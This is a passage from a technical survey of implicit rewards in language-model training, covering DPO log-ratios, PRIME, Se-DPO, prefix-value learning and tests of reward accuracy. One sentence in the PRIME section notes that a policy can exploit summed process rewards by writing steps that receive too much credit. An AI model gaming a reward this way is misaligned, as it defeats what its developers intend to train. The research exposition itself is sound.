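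Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared the two kinds of value in *Merge and Guide*, steering a 7-billion-parameter model toward two goals at once. Their trained value model has one output for each vocabulary entry, so a single pass gives the value of every possible next token. They took the log-ratios from models trained with PPO. The table gives the hypervolume, which measures the quality and range of the trade-offs a method can reach between the two goals (higher is better).

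| Goals | No guidance | Log-ratio | Trained value model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Helpful and humorous | 9.46 | 9.65 | 10.95 |
| Helpful and harmless | 6.87 | 7.12 | 7.18 |
| Faithful and well-liked summaries | 2.56 | 2.64 | 2.58 |

The trained value model did much better than the log-ratio on humour, about as well on harmlessness, and slightly worse on summaries. Xie and colleagues attribute this to differences in how hard each preference is to optimize. A log-ratio is only as good as the tuned model it comes from, and their PPO training for humour was unstable and repeatedly stopped early because the policy had drifted too far. The trained value model avoided this problem because it learned to predict the scores directly.

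This explanation is plausible, but nobody successfully retrained the humour model to see whether the gap closed. The comparison also favours the trained model, because the same reward models supplied its training targets and graded the results. A separate evaluation by GPT-4 didn't include the log-ratio method.

These trained value models worked well for choosing single tokens, so the token-level failure in the IVG experiments doesn't hold in general. Xie and colleagues tuned the guidance strength for each task, while Liu and colleagues chose it on one model and reused it for the others. This may explain part of the difference in results.

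The choice also depends on what a developer already has. A log-ratio needs no further training if a tuned and an untuned copy exist, but it takes two extra passes per token. A trained value model takes one extra pass, but it needs a set of scored texts and took about 22 GPU-hours to train in these experiments. Neither method helps much if the base model gives good continuations almost no probability, because both only reweight or select from its continuations.

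### Adding token rewards to a final score

Log-ratios can also provide a reward for every token during reinforcement learning. The best-known method is PRIME, from Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*. PRIME trains two language models side by side: the policy, and an implicit reward model $\pi_\phi$ whose log-ratios serve as token rewards. Both start from the same fine-tuned model. As *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes it, one round goes as follows:

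1. The policy writes several answers to each prompt, and a checker marks each one 1 or 0.
2. The program keeps only prompts with both passes and fails.
3. The implicit reward model trains on these answers and their marks.
4. The program combines the token rewards with the marks to get advantages, and updates the policy.

Step 3 treats the summed log-ratio of a whole answer as the log-odds that it passes:

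$$\mathcal{L} = -R\log\sigma(\hat r_\phi) - (1-R)\log\big(1-\sigma(\hat r_\phi)\big), \qquad \hat r_\phi = \beta\sum_t\log\frac{\pi_\phi(y_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid s_t)}$$

If an answer's log-ratios add up to an implicit reward of 2, the predicted chance of a pass is 88%. If the answer fails, the loss is 2.13, and the update makes the answer less likely under $\pi_\phi$. If it passes, the loss is only 0.13. The pass/fail labels apply to whole answers, so individual steps don't need labels.

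The advantage of token $t$ in answer $i$ is, in outline,

$$\hat A_{i,t} = \Big(\sum_{l\ge t}\hat r_{i,l} - b_i\Big) + \hat A_i^{\text{RLOO}}$$

where $\hat r_{i,l}$ is the implicit reward of token $l$ and the baseline $b_i$ comes from the implicit rewards of the other answers. Suppose a failed answer has three steps and belongs to the earlier group with scores 1, 0, 0 and 1, so that its RLOO advantage is −0.67. The second step contains the mistake. Leaving out $b_i$, the calculation is:

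| Step | Implicit reward | Sum from this step on | With the RLOO advantage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | +0.8 | −1.0 | −1.67 |
| 2 (mistake) | −1.5 | −1.8 | −2.47 |
| 3 | −0.3 | −0.3 | −0.97 |

The step with the mistake gets the most negative advantage, whereas RLOO alone would give all three steps −0.67. The first step still gets a negative advantage despite its positive reward, because the sum includes the rewards of all later steps. This sum is the answer's total implicit reward minus the part accumulated before the step, so the implicit value of the prefix acts as a baseline, much as a critic's prediction does at $\lambda = 1$.

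Updating the reward model every round keeps it trained on the kind of answers the policy currently writes. PRIME also skips the stage of training a reward model beforehand.

Cui and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B on examples and then applied PRIME, which raised average performance on several mathematics and programming benchmarks by 15.1%. The resulting model outperformed Qwen's instruction-tuned version on seven benchmarks with 10% as much training data. Cui and colleagues report using four answers to each of 150,000 problems for reinforcement learning, or 600,000 answers in total. Qwen's version used 32 answers to each of 66,000 problems, about 2.1 million in total, and a reward model with 72 billion parameters. The 15.1% gain comes from the whole reinforcement learning stage, so it doesn't show how much the token rewards contributed.

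In earlier work on the same kind of reward model, Yuan and colleagues found that adding answers per problem helped more than adding problems, and that the problems had to be relevant to the intended task. Adding step labels from *Math-Shepherd* brought no further improvement.

The main risk in PRIME is that many small errors add up. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* describes this as a general weakness of summed process rewards, which a policy can exploit by writing steps that get too much credit. If the reward model overrates each token of a certain style by 0.001, the summed reward at the first token of a 1,000-token answer in that style is a full point too high, which is the difference between a pass and a fail. The baseline removes this error only if the other answers share it. Training the reward model on new pass/fail marks corrects an answer's total, but the model can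 still give too much credit to some tokens and too little to others.

PRIME needs a pass or fail mark for every new answer, so it can't be applied directly to a letter of condolence. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) instead trains the implicit reward model with a DPO loss on comparisons between two runs of the same task, and uses it to give each of an agent's actions its own reward. The reference model is the policy that produced the runs rather than the model from before training. Because a soft value is an average over the reference model's completions, this choice keeps the values tied to the current policy. But the derivation of the log-ratio as a change in value assumes that a prefix and a token determine the next state. When a tool can return different results for the same action, the log-ratio leaves out the change in value caused by the particular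 result, so the sum of the log-ratios over a run can differ from the run's actual reward.

### Weighting tokens in DPO

The third use applies the log-ratios to the DPO training that produces them. Ordinary DPO adds up a text's token rewards with equal weight. Zhao and colleagues' method, Se-DPO, gives each token a weight $c_t$, called its credit:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\Big(\sum_{t} c_t\,\hat r_t\;\text{(chosen)} \;-\; \sum_{t} c_t\,\hat r_t\;\text{(rejected)}\Big)$$

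Zhao and colleagues show that, if errors at different tokens are independent, the least noisy weighting is proportional to the size of a token's true reward divided by the variance of its error. Neither quantity is known, so they use the size of the current implicit reward in place of the first and the reference model's uncertainty about the next token in place of the second. This uncertainty had a rank correlation of 0.86 with how much a token's implicit reward varied between checkpoints in the second half of training. They use a very small neural network to turn the two numbers into a credit for each token, then rescale the credits to average 1 within each answer.

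The credits have to change during training because the rewards they are based on also change. In a plain DPO run on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, only 56% of the tokens with the largest implicit rewards early in training were still among the largest late in training. The learned credits shifted even more in the separate Se-DPO run with the 33.6% overlap, where the correlation between their early and final rankings was 0.49.

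The table shows results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, trained on about 60,000 pairs that a reward model had ranked. Arena-Hard and MT-Bench also use a language model as judge. The fixed-credit version calculated the credits once, early in training.

| Method | AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate (%) | Arena-Hard win rate (%) | MT-Bench score (of 10) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DPO | 40.8 | 36.2 | 8.2 |
| DPO with fixed credit | 41.2 | 38.3 | 8.1 |
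| Se-DPO | 50.6 | 43.3 | 6.9 |

Updating the credits clearly mattered, and on a smaller model it added 7% to the training time. Se-DPO's answers on AlpacaEval were about a fifth longer than DPO's, but its length-controlled win rate was also higher, at 47.4% compared with 38.2% for DPO.

The fall on MT-Bench is a reason for caution. With preference labels from a different reward model, Se-DPO also scored below DPO, 7.4 against 8.0. There it scored 9.6 for writing but only 3.9 for mathematics and 4.6 for programming. Zhao and colleagues give no such breakdown for DPO, so it's unclear which abilities got worse. The method may also reinforce its own errors, because a token with a large implicit reward gets more credit, so the next update changes it more. Keeping the average credit at 1 limits the total but doesn't stop credit from collecting on the wrong tokens. Se-DPO needs only comparisons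 and a reference model, so a developer has to test it on tasks outside the preference data to notice such a failure.

Ji and Wan (2026), in *TLRS-DPO*, instead treat a token in a rejected answer as risky if its log-ratio is unusually high, and add a penalty that makes it less likely. They report relative gains over DPO of 10.6% on AlpacaEval 2.0 and 12.9% on Arena-Hard. However, a rejected answer can contain good steps. In the running example, a text that goes through step A and then fails has a log-ratio of +0.33 at A and −0.93 over the rest. A penalty on high log-ratios would make A less likely, even though it is the only good choice in the text.

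## How accurate implicit rewards are

Methods that use log-ratios to search, train or weight tokens assume that the log-ratios track how good a text is, but the theory guarantees only that they fit some reward. Researchers have tested how close that reward is to the intended one by checking whether it ranks pairs of unseen answers correctly, whether it locates the first wrong step in a solution, and whether it agrees with a value that a separate model has learned to predict. Ranking finished answers tests only the total log-ratio of each text, while finding errors also tests how that total is divided among the tokens.

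### Ranking unseen answers

An explicit and an implicit reward model can start from the same language model and learn from the same comparisons with the same loss, so that they differ only in how they score a text. The explicit model computes the score from the hidden state at the end of the text, while the implicit model adds up log-ratios. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared the two under these conditions, using six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families and three runs of each setup.

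They trained one set of reward models on comparisons of chat answers. To change the wording of the test answers but not their meaning, they had GPT-4.1 paraphrase them or translate them into French or Spanish. Mathematics and code served as new subjects. They trained a second set on comparisons of mathematics solutions. For these models, a different collection of mathematics comparisons supplied the change of wording, and chat and code were the new subjects. The table shows how often each kind of model gave the better answer the higher reward:

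| Training data | Test | Explicit (%) | Implicit (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chat | Unseen chat answers | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| Chat | Paraphrased or translated answers | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| Chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |
| Mathematics | Unseen solutions of the same kind | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| Mathematics | Solutions from another collection | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5 | 51.7 |

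The implicit models were less accurate than the explicit models whenever the wording changed, and after training on mathematics their accuracy fell almost to chance. They were also less accurate on ordinary unseen chat answers. Razin and colleagues attribute this to the same weakness, since new answers resemble the training answers in structure but use different words. On new subjects, the implicit models did about as well as the explicit models or better. No one has yet explained their ten-point lead on mathematics and code after chat training.

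Explicit models also separated the answers more widely. On unseen chat answers, the average gap between two rewards was 1.01 standard deviations for explicit models and 0.81 for implicit ones. Earlier work by some of the same researchers found that small gaps slow reinforcement learning.

### Why the wording matters

The difference comes from how a training step on one pair of answers changes the score of another answer. Suppose training leaves the hidden states fixed and adjusts only the output layer. A step on a chosen answer $y_c$ and a rejected answer $y_r$ then changes the explicit score of some other answer $y$ in proportion to

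$$h_y \cdot (h_{y_c} - h_{y_r})$$

where $h$ is the hidden state at the end of each answer. The score rises if the hidden state of $y$ is more like that of the chosen answer, whatever words it uses. Paraphrases tend to have similar hidden states, so they tend to rise together.

The change in an implicit reward is a sum over pairs of tokens, one from $y$ and one from a training answer. Each pair contributes the similarity of the hidden states before the two tokens, multiplied by a coefficient that depends on the tokens. When the training token comes from the chosen answer, the coefficient is positive if the two tokens are the same. If they differ, it can be negative, especially when each is a likely substitute for the other, because raising one token's probability lowers that of its substitutes.

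Suppose answers are one token long and a model is trained to rank "Yes" above "No". Training raises the logit of "Yes" and lowers the logit of "No", but leaves the logits of "Sure" and "Nope" alone. Because probabilities must add up to 1, the probabilities of "Sure" and "Nope" still change, but by the same factor. Their implicit rewards stay equal, so the model ranks them no better than chance. Razin and colleagues prove this for one-token answers and fixed hidden states. An explicit reward model can rank "Sure" above "Nope" if its hidden states for "Sure" and "Yes" are similar.

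With longer answers, an implicit model can do worse than chance. In a controlled test, the prompts asked whether the model agreed with a statement. The researchers wrote four preferred answers that agreed and four rejected answers that disagreed. Explicit and implicit reward models both learned to rank these answers perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit models still scored 100%, while the implicit models scored about 2%. Training changed all the parameters, so the effect doesn't depend on fixed hidden states. It was much stronger than in the chat experiments, probably because eight answers are a very narrow training set.

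Razin and colleagues also trained explicit models on the hidden states at every token, and implicit models without a reference model. Neither change accounted for the gap.

### Judging without being able to write

Another explanation is that an implicit reward model has a harder task to learn. Raising an answer's implicit reward means making the answer more probable, so the model would have to learn to write good answers in order to recognize them.

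Razin and colleagues tested this on Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Checking a proposed route is easy, but nobody knows a fast general method for finding one. They trained reward models with 1 billion parameters on pairs of routes, one correct and one incorrect. The implicit model ranked 99.3% of unseen pairs correctly, compared with 98.0% for the explicit model. When asked to write routes, the implicit model produced no correct cycle for any network in the training or test data.

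A model can learn to judge answers without learning to write correct ones, because it can give every correct answer a reward at least $\delta$ higher than every incorrect one while multiplying the total probability of correct answers by no more than $e^{\delta/\beta}$. If the reference model writes a correct cycle once in a trillion attempts and $\delta/\beta = 3$, the tuned model can meet this condition while writing one no more than about once in 50 billion attempts. The difficulty of writing correct answers may still help explain why policies trained with DPO sometimes do worse than policies trained by reinforcement learning.

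### Finding the first wrong step

PRIME uses the implicit process reward model, which Yuan and colleagues introduced in 2024. Such models have scored low on ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first mistake in a solution. In *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026) measured F1 scores of 30.9 with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and 32.5 with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Models trained on *Math-Shepherd*'s rollout labels for the same solutions scored lower, at 21.8 and 27.8. A model trained on human step labels scored 56.5 in the Qwen team's experiments described earlier.

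The order reversed when Jia and colleagues used the Qwen-based reward models to choose among finished solutions. The implicit model chose a correct solution 49.6% of the time and the rollout-trained model 53.8%, averaged over three solution generators and groups of 8 to 64 candidates. Taking the most common answer gave 50.2%, so the implicit model did not improve on that method.

In *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) attribute the poor step scores to a mismatch between training and use. The loss constrains only the total score, as in the earlier example of two models with identical loss, but users read the score of each step. A model can give credit to formatting that happens to go with success. The solutions in this study marked their steps with labels such as "assess" and "verify". ProcessBench solutions don't have these labels, so any credit the model gives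 them is useless there.

Their method, prefix-value learning, applies the pass/fail result $R$ to every prefix of the solution. It first averages the log-ratios so far:

$$\bar v_t = \frac{\beta}{t}\sum_{i\le t}\log\frac{\pi_\phi(y_i\mid s_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i\mid s_i)}$$

It then reduces the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[R\log\sigma(\bar v_t - m) + (1-R)\log\sigma(-\bar v_t - m)\Big]$$

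where $T$ is the number of tokens. The margin $m$, set to 5, pushes the scores of passing and failing solutions apart. Using the final result as the label for every prefix is the same idea as Monte Carlo regression for a critic. A model that puts all its credit on the endings now has a higher loss than one that separates good beginnings from bad ones.

The table gives average F1 scores on ProcessBench for reward models trained on the same solutions:

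| Base model | DPO | Implicit process reward model | Prefix-value learning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 27.8 | 25.4 | 39.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 42.4 | 42.2 | 45.6 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 27.5 | 27.9 | 34.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 31.9 | 30.0 | 38.3 |

The gain was large for the small models and modest for the 8-billion-parameter one. These figures come from scoring each step by its own tokens only. Earlier work summed over the whole prefix instead. With that rule, the smallest model's scores fell to 23.8 for the implicit process reward model and 32.1 for prefix-value learning. Prefix-value learning still scored higher, so the improvement doesn't depend on the scoring rule.

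The new scores rank prefixes but are not probabilities of success. The ratio of the two models' probabilities always averages 1 over the reference model's texts. If 30% of the texts for a prompt pass, the average ratio for their prefixes can be at most 1/0.3. For prefixes of 100 tokens and the paper's β of 10, this limits the average score of passing prefixes on new texts to $10\log(1/0.3)/100 = 0.12$, far below the margin of 5. The model can therefore reach this margin only by lowering the scores of failing prefixes.

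Changes in the model's value from one token to the next are still unreliable. Gao and colleagues took 2,500 possible next tokens in partial solutions, ran one rollout from each, and compared the result with the change in value. The correlation was 0.02, no larger than its standard error. Even exact values might do little better on this test, because one token rarely decides the outcome. If true changes had a standard deviation of 0.05, their correlation with a single pass or fail would be about 0.1. The value of the prefix was more informative, ranking a passing continuation above a failing one about 64% of the time.

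The quality of the token rewards also affected reinforcement learning. The smallest Qwen model averaged 14.5% accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks after GRPO with only pass/fail scores. Adding token rewards from prefix-value learning raised this to 16.3%. Adding those from the implicit process reward model lowered it to 13.3%, so token rewards that divide credit badly can be worse than pass/fail scores alone.

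A value that predicts success stays high after a wrong step that the model usually corrects. Jia and colleagues instead start from the principle that a solution is correct only if every step is. Their model predicts the probability $p_t$ that each prefix contains an error, then takes an average of these predictions, with weights proportional to $e^{p_t/\alpha}$, to predict whether the final answer is wrong. At $\alpha = 1$, error probabilities of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9 combine to 0.52, compared with a plain average of 0.37. The method raised the F1 scores to 37.6 and 40.2, although the researchers chose $\alpha$ using part of ProcessBench. It also assumes that a right answer means sound reasoning, which isn't always true.

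### Explicit reward models for unfinished texts

Explicit reward models have the opposite problem. They rank finished answers well, but training ignores their scores at earlier tokens, which are close to noise. Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, adds two terms to the usual comparison loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}}$, for both the chosen and the rejected answer:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}} + 0.1\sum_t (r_t - r_{t+1})^2 + 0.01\sum_t (r_t - r_T)^2$$

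Here $r_t$ is the model's score after token $t$ and $r_T$ is its final score. Training treats the later score in each bracket as a fixed target. The first added term is temporal-difference learning, and the second is Monte Carlo regression with the model's final score in place of an observed one. Each term alone is smallest when the score at every token equals the expected final score. The method, called temporally coherent reward modeling, needs no step labels or additional outputs.

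Nikulkov trained all the models on 90% of a public set of 80,000 comparisons and tested them on the rest. The table shows how often each ranked two answers correctly from the full texts and from only the first halves:

| Base model | Ordinary, full / half (%) | Implicit, full / half (%) | Coherent, full / half (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 83.9 / 48.0 | 78.2 / 73.6 | 84.2 / 63.5 |
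| Qwen3 8B | 90.3 / 52.0 | 83.0 / 77.8 | 90.4 / 74.3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 93.5 / 60.1 | 82.6 / 78.3 | 93.6 / 88.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.6 / 51.1 | 84.4 / 79.8 | 92.5 / 84.7 |

The paper's abstract reports a gain on half-finished texts from 50% to 88.9%, but the ordinary 32-billion-parameter model already scored 60.1%. The implicit models did best on half-finished texts for some of the smaller base models, but they then levelled off at about 80%, and they trailed by 6 to 11 points on full texts at every size. The comparison is less evenly matched than the one by Razin and colleagues, because the implicit models used different training software and a learning rate 20 times lower.

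On the mathematics benchmark ProcessBench, a coherent model with 8 billion parameters scored 44.9, slightly above an implicit model's 43.2 and far below the 78.3 of a 72-billion-parameter model trained on step labels. The coherent model scored only 23.7 when trained on general preferences instead of mathematics solutions, so the ability to score partial texts well evidently doesn't carry over from one kind of writing to another.

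The scores only approximate expected final rewards. They became more accurate as the text went on, but the remaining error was positively correlated with the score, so high scores tended to be too low and low scores too high. The scores also reflect how the writers of the training data would continue a text, which may differ from how the current policy would continue it.

The approximation was still good enough for PPO. Using one frozen model as both the reward model and the critic cut peak memory by 27% and time per training step by 19%, while scores from a separate reward model stayed comparable. When the critic had a small trainable addition, a language-model judge preferred the resulting policy in 33.7% of comparisons, against 34.3% for the ordinary policy. These runs used $\lambda = 1$, where an inaccurate critic adds noise but no bias, so they don't show that the token-by-token scores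 are accurate.

### A trained value compared with a log-ratio

*Offline Reinforcement Learning for LLM Multi-Step Reasoning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2024) compared the two kinds of value directly. Its method, OREO, trains a policy and a separate value model together on stored solutions to satisfy the soft-value equation. If they satisfied it exactly, β times the log-ratio of a step would equal the change in the trained value.

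In a grade-school problem, one candidate step wrongly concluded that Betty had $50 + $30 = $80. The trained value fell from 0.816 to 0.385 at this step, while the change computed from the policy's log-ratio was much smaller. Both measures still favoured the correct alternative, but in a harder competition problem only the trained value did. These two selected examples don't show how often the log-ratio fails, but they are consistent with the Integrated Value Guidance and Merge and Guide experiments, in which trained values mostly guided generation better.

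Wang and colleagues suggest that the cause is that a policy computes the probabilities of all possible next tokens from a single hidden state, before it has processed any of them, while the value model processes the whole step before scoring it. This fits the finding that explicit rewards handle paraphrases better. It also means that the log-ratio may react late to a wrong number, since the policy can take that number into account only when it predicts later tokens.

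*Direct Value Optimization*, by Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025), tries to make the log-ratios accurate by training them directly on values. It estimates the value of each step with a tree search or a trained value model, then fits β times the step's log-ratio to the change in value. Three rounds of this raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's accuracy on competition mathematics from 22.5% to 26.5%. The gain is evidence of a better policy, but it doesn't measure how closely the policy's log-ratios match the values of new texts.

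### When preferred answers lose probability

The equations that Razin and colleagues use for paraphrases also show how DPO can make both answers in a pair less likely while widening the gap between them. Suppose two solutions differ in only one number, which is followed by the same 20 tokens in both. The model gives each of these 20 tokens a probability of 0.9 after the right number and 0.6 after the wrong one.

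DPO tries to raise the first probability and lower the second. If the hidden states in the two places are nearly the same, both changes act on the same output weights. The push to raise a token is proportional to one minus its probability, here 0.1, and the push to lower it is 0.4. The net effect lowers the token's logit in both places. Suppose also that the model gave the right and wrong numbers probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3. If different positions don't affect each other, the changes in log-probability, in units of the step size, are:

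| Part of the text | Preferred solution | Rejected solution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The differing number | +0.8 | −1.2 |
| The 20 tokens after it | −1.2 | −4.8 |
| Total | −0.4 | −6.0 |

The gap grows by 5.6, so the loss falls even though the preferred solution has become less likely. If only ten shared tokens had followed the number, the preferred solution would have gained 0.2.

The implicit reward still ranks this pair correctly, but it is now less reliable elsewhere. A continuation that gains the lost probability may receive a higher reward than the preferred solution, although nobody has compared the two. The running total of the log-ratio also drifts downward along a good text, which a user could mistake for small errors. If good writing loses 0.02 per token, a 300-token draft has a total of −6 and an equally good 100-token draft has −2. Comparing drafts of the same length, as chunk-by-chunk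 search does, avoids most of this problem.

Rafailov and colleagues showed that some decline is expected when the reference model has already trained on the chosen answers, so a decline alone doesn't mean that training has gone wrong.

### Checks before relying on an implicit reward

Ranking is the easiest ability to test. A user can collect a few hundred pairs of the kind of text the model will score, have people choose the better text in each pair, and count how often the implicit reward agrees with them. With 400 pairs, an accuracy of 65% has a standard error of about 2.4 percentage points. An explicit reward model and the rule "choose the longer answer" are useful comparisons. An implicit reward that is no more accurate than the length rule has probably learned little beyond a preference for longer answers.

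The next test is to have a language model paraphrase the answers, then use the implicit reward to rank them again. It helps to paraphrase only one answer in some pairs, because changing both may hide a preference for particular words. A large drop in accuracy means that the reward depends on the wording and will be a poor guide to texts in another style.

Implicit rewards need further tests if they will be used to score unfinished texts. The user can keep only the first half of each answer in a pair and check whether the summed log-ratios still favour the better answer. In Nikulkov's experiments, those of the implicit models did so 74% to 80% of the time. To test scores for single tokens, the user can change one fact in each of a hundred good answers and check whether the log-ratios fall at the change or soon after it. Making harmless substitutions, such as synonyms, in a second set of answers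 shows how much of the fall occurs because the new word is unexpected.

If a trusted score exists, the user can also compare prefix totals with scored rollouts, one prompt at a time. The score has to come from outside the two models, because their log-ratios always agree with the soft values of their own implicit reward. The comparison should include successful and failed texts together, because even a perfect value is, on average, too low for texts that go on to succeed and too high for those that go on to fail.

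When running DPO, it helps to record the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers separately, since the loss reflects only the gap between them. If the chosen answers' log-probabilities fall sharply, one can find out where the probability went by sampling new answers and having people compare them with the reference model's. If a model ranks finished answers well but fails on partial texts and planted errors, its log-ratios can still be used to choose among complete drafts, but they shouldn't be used as rewards for single tokens.
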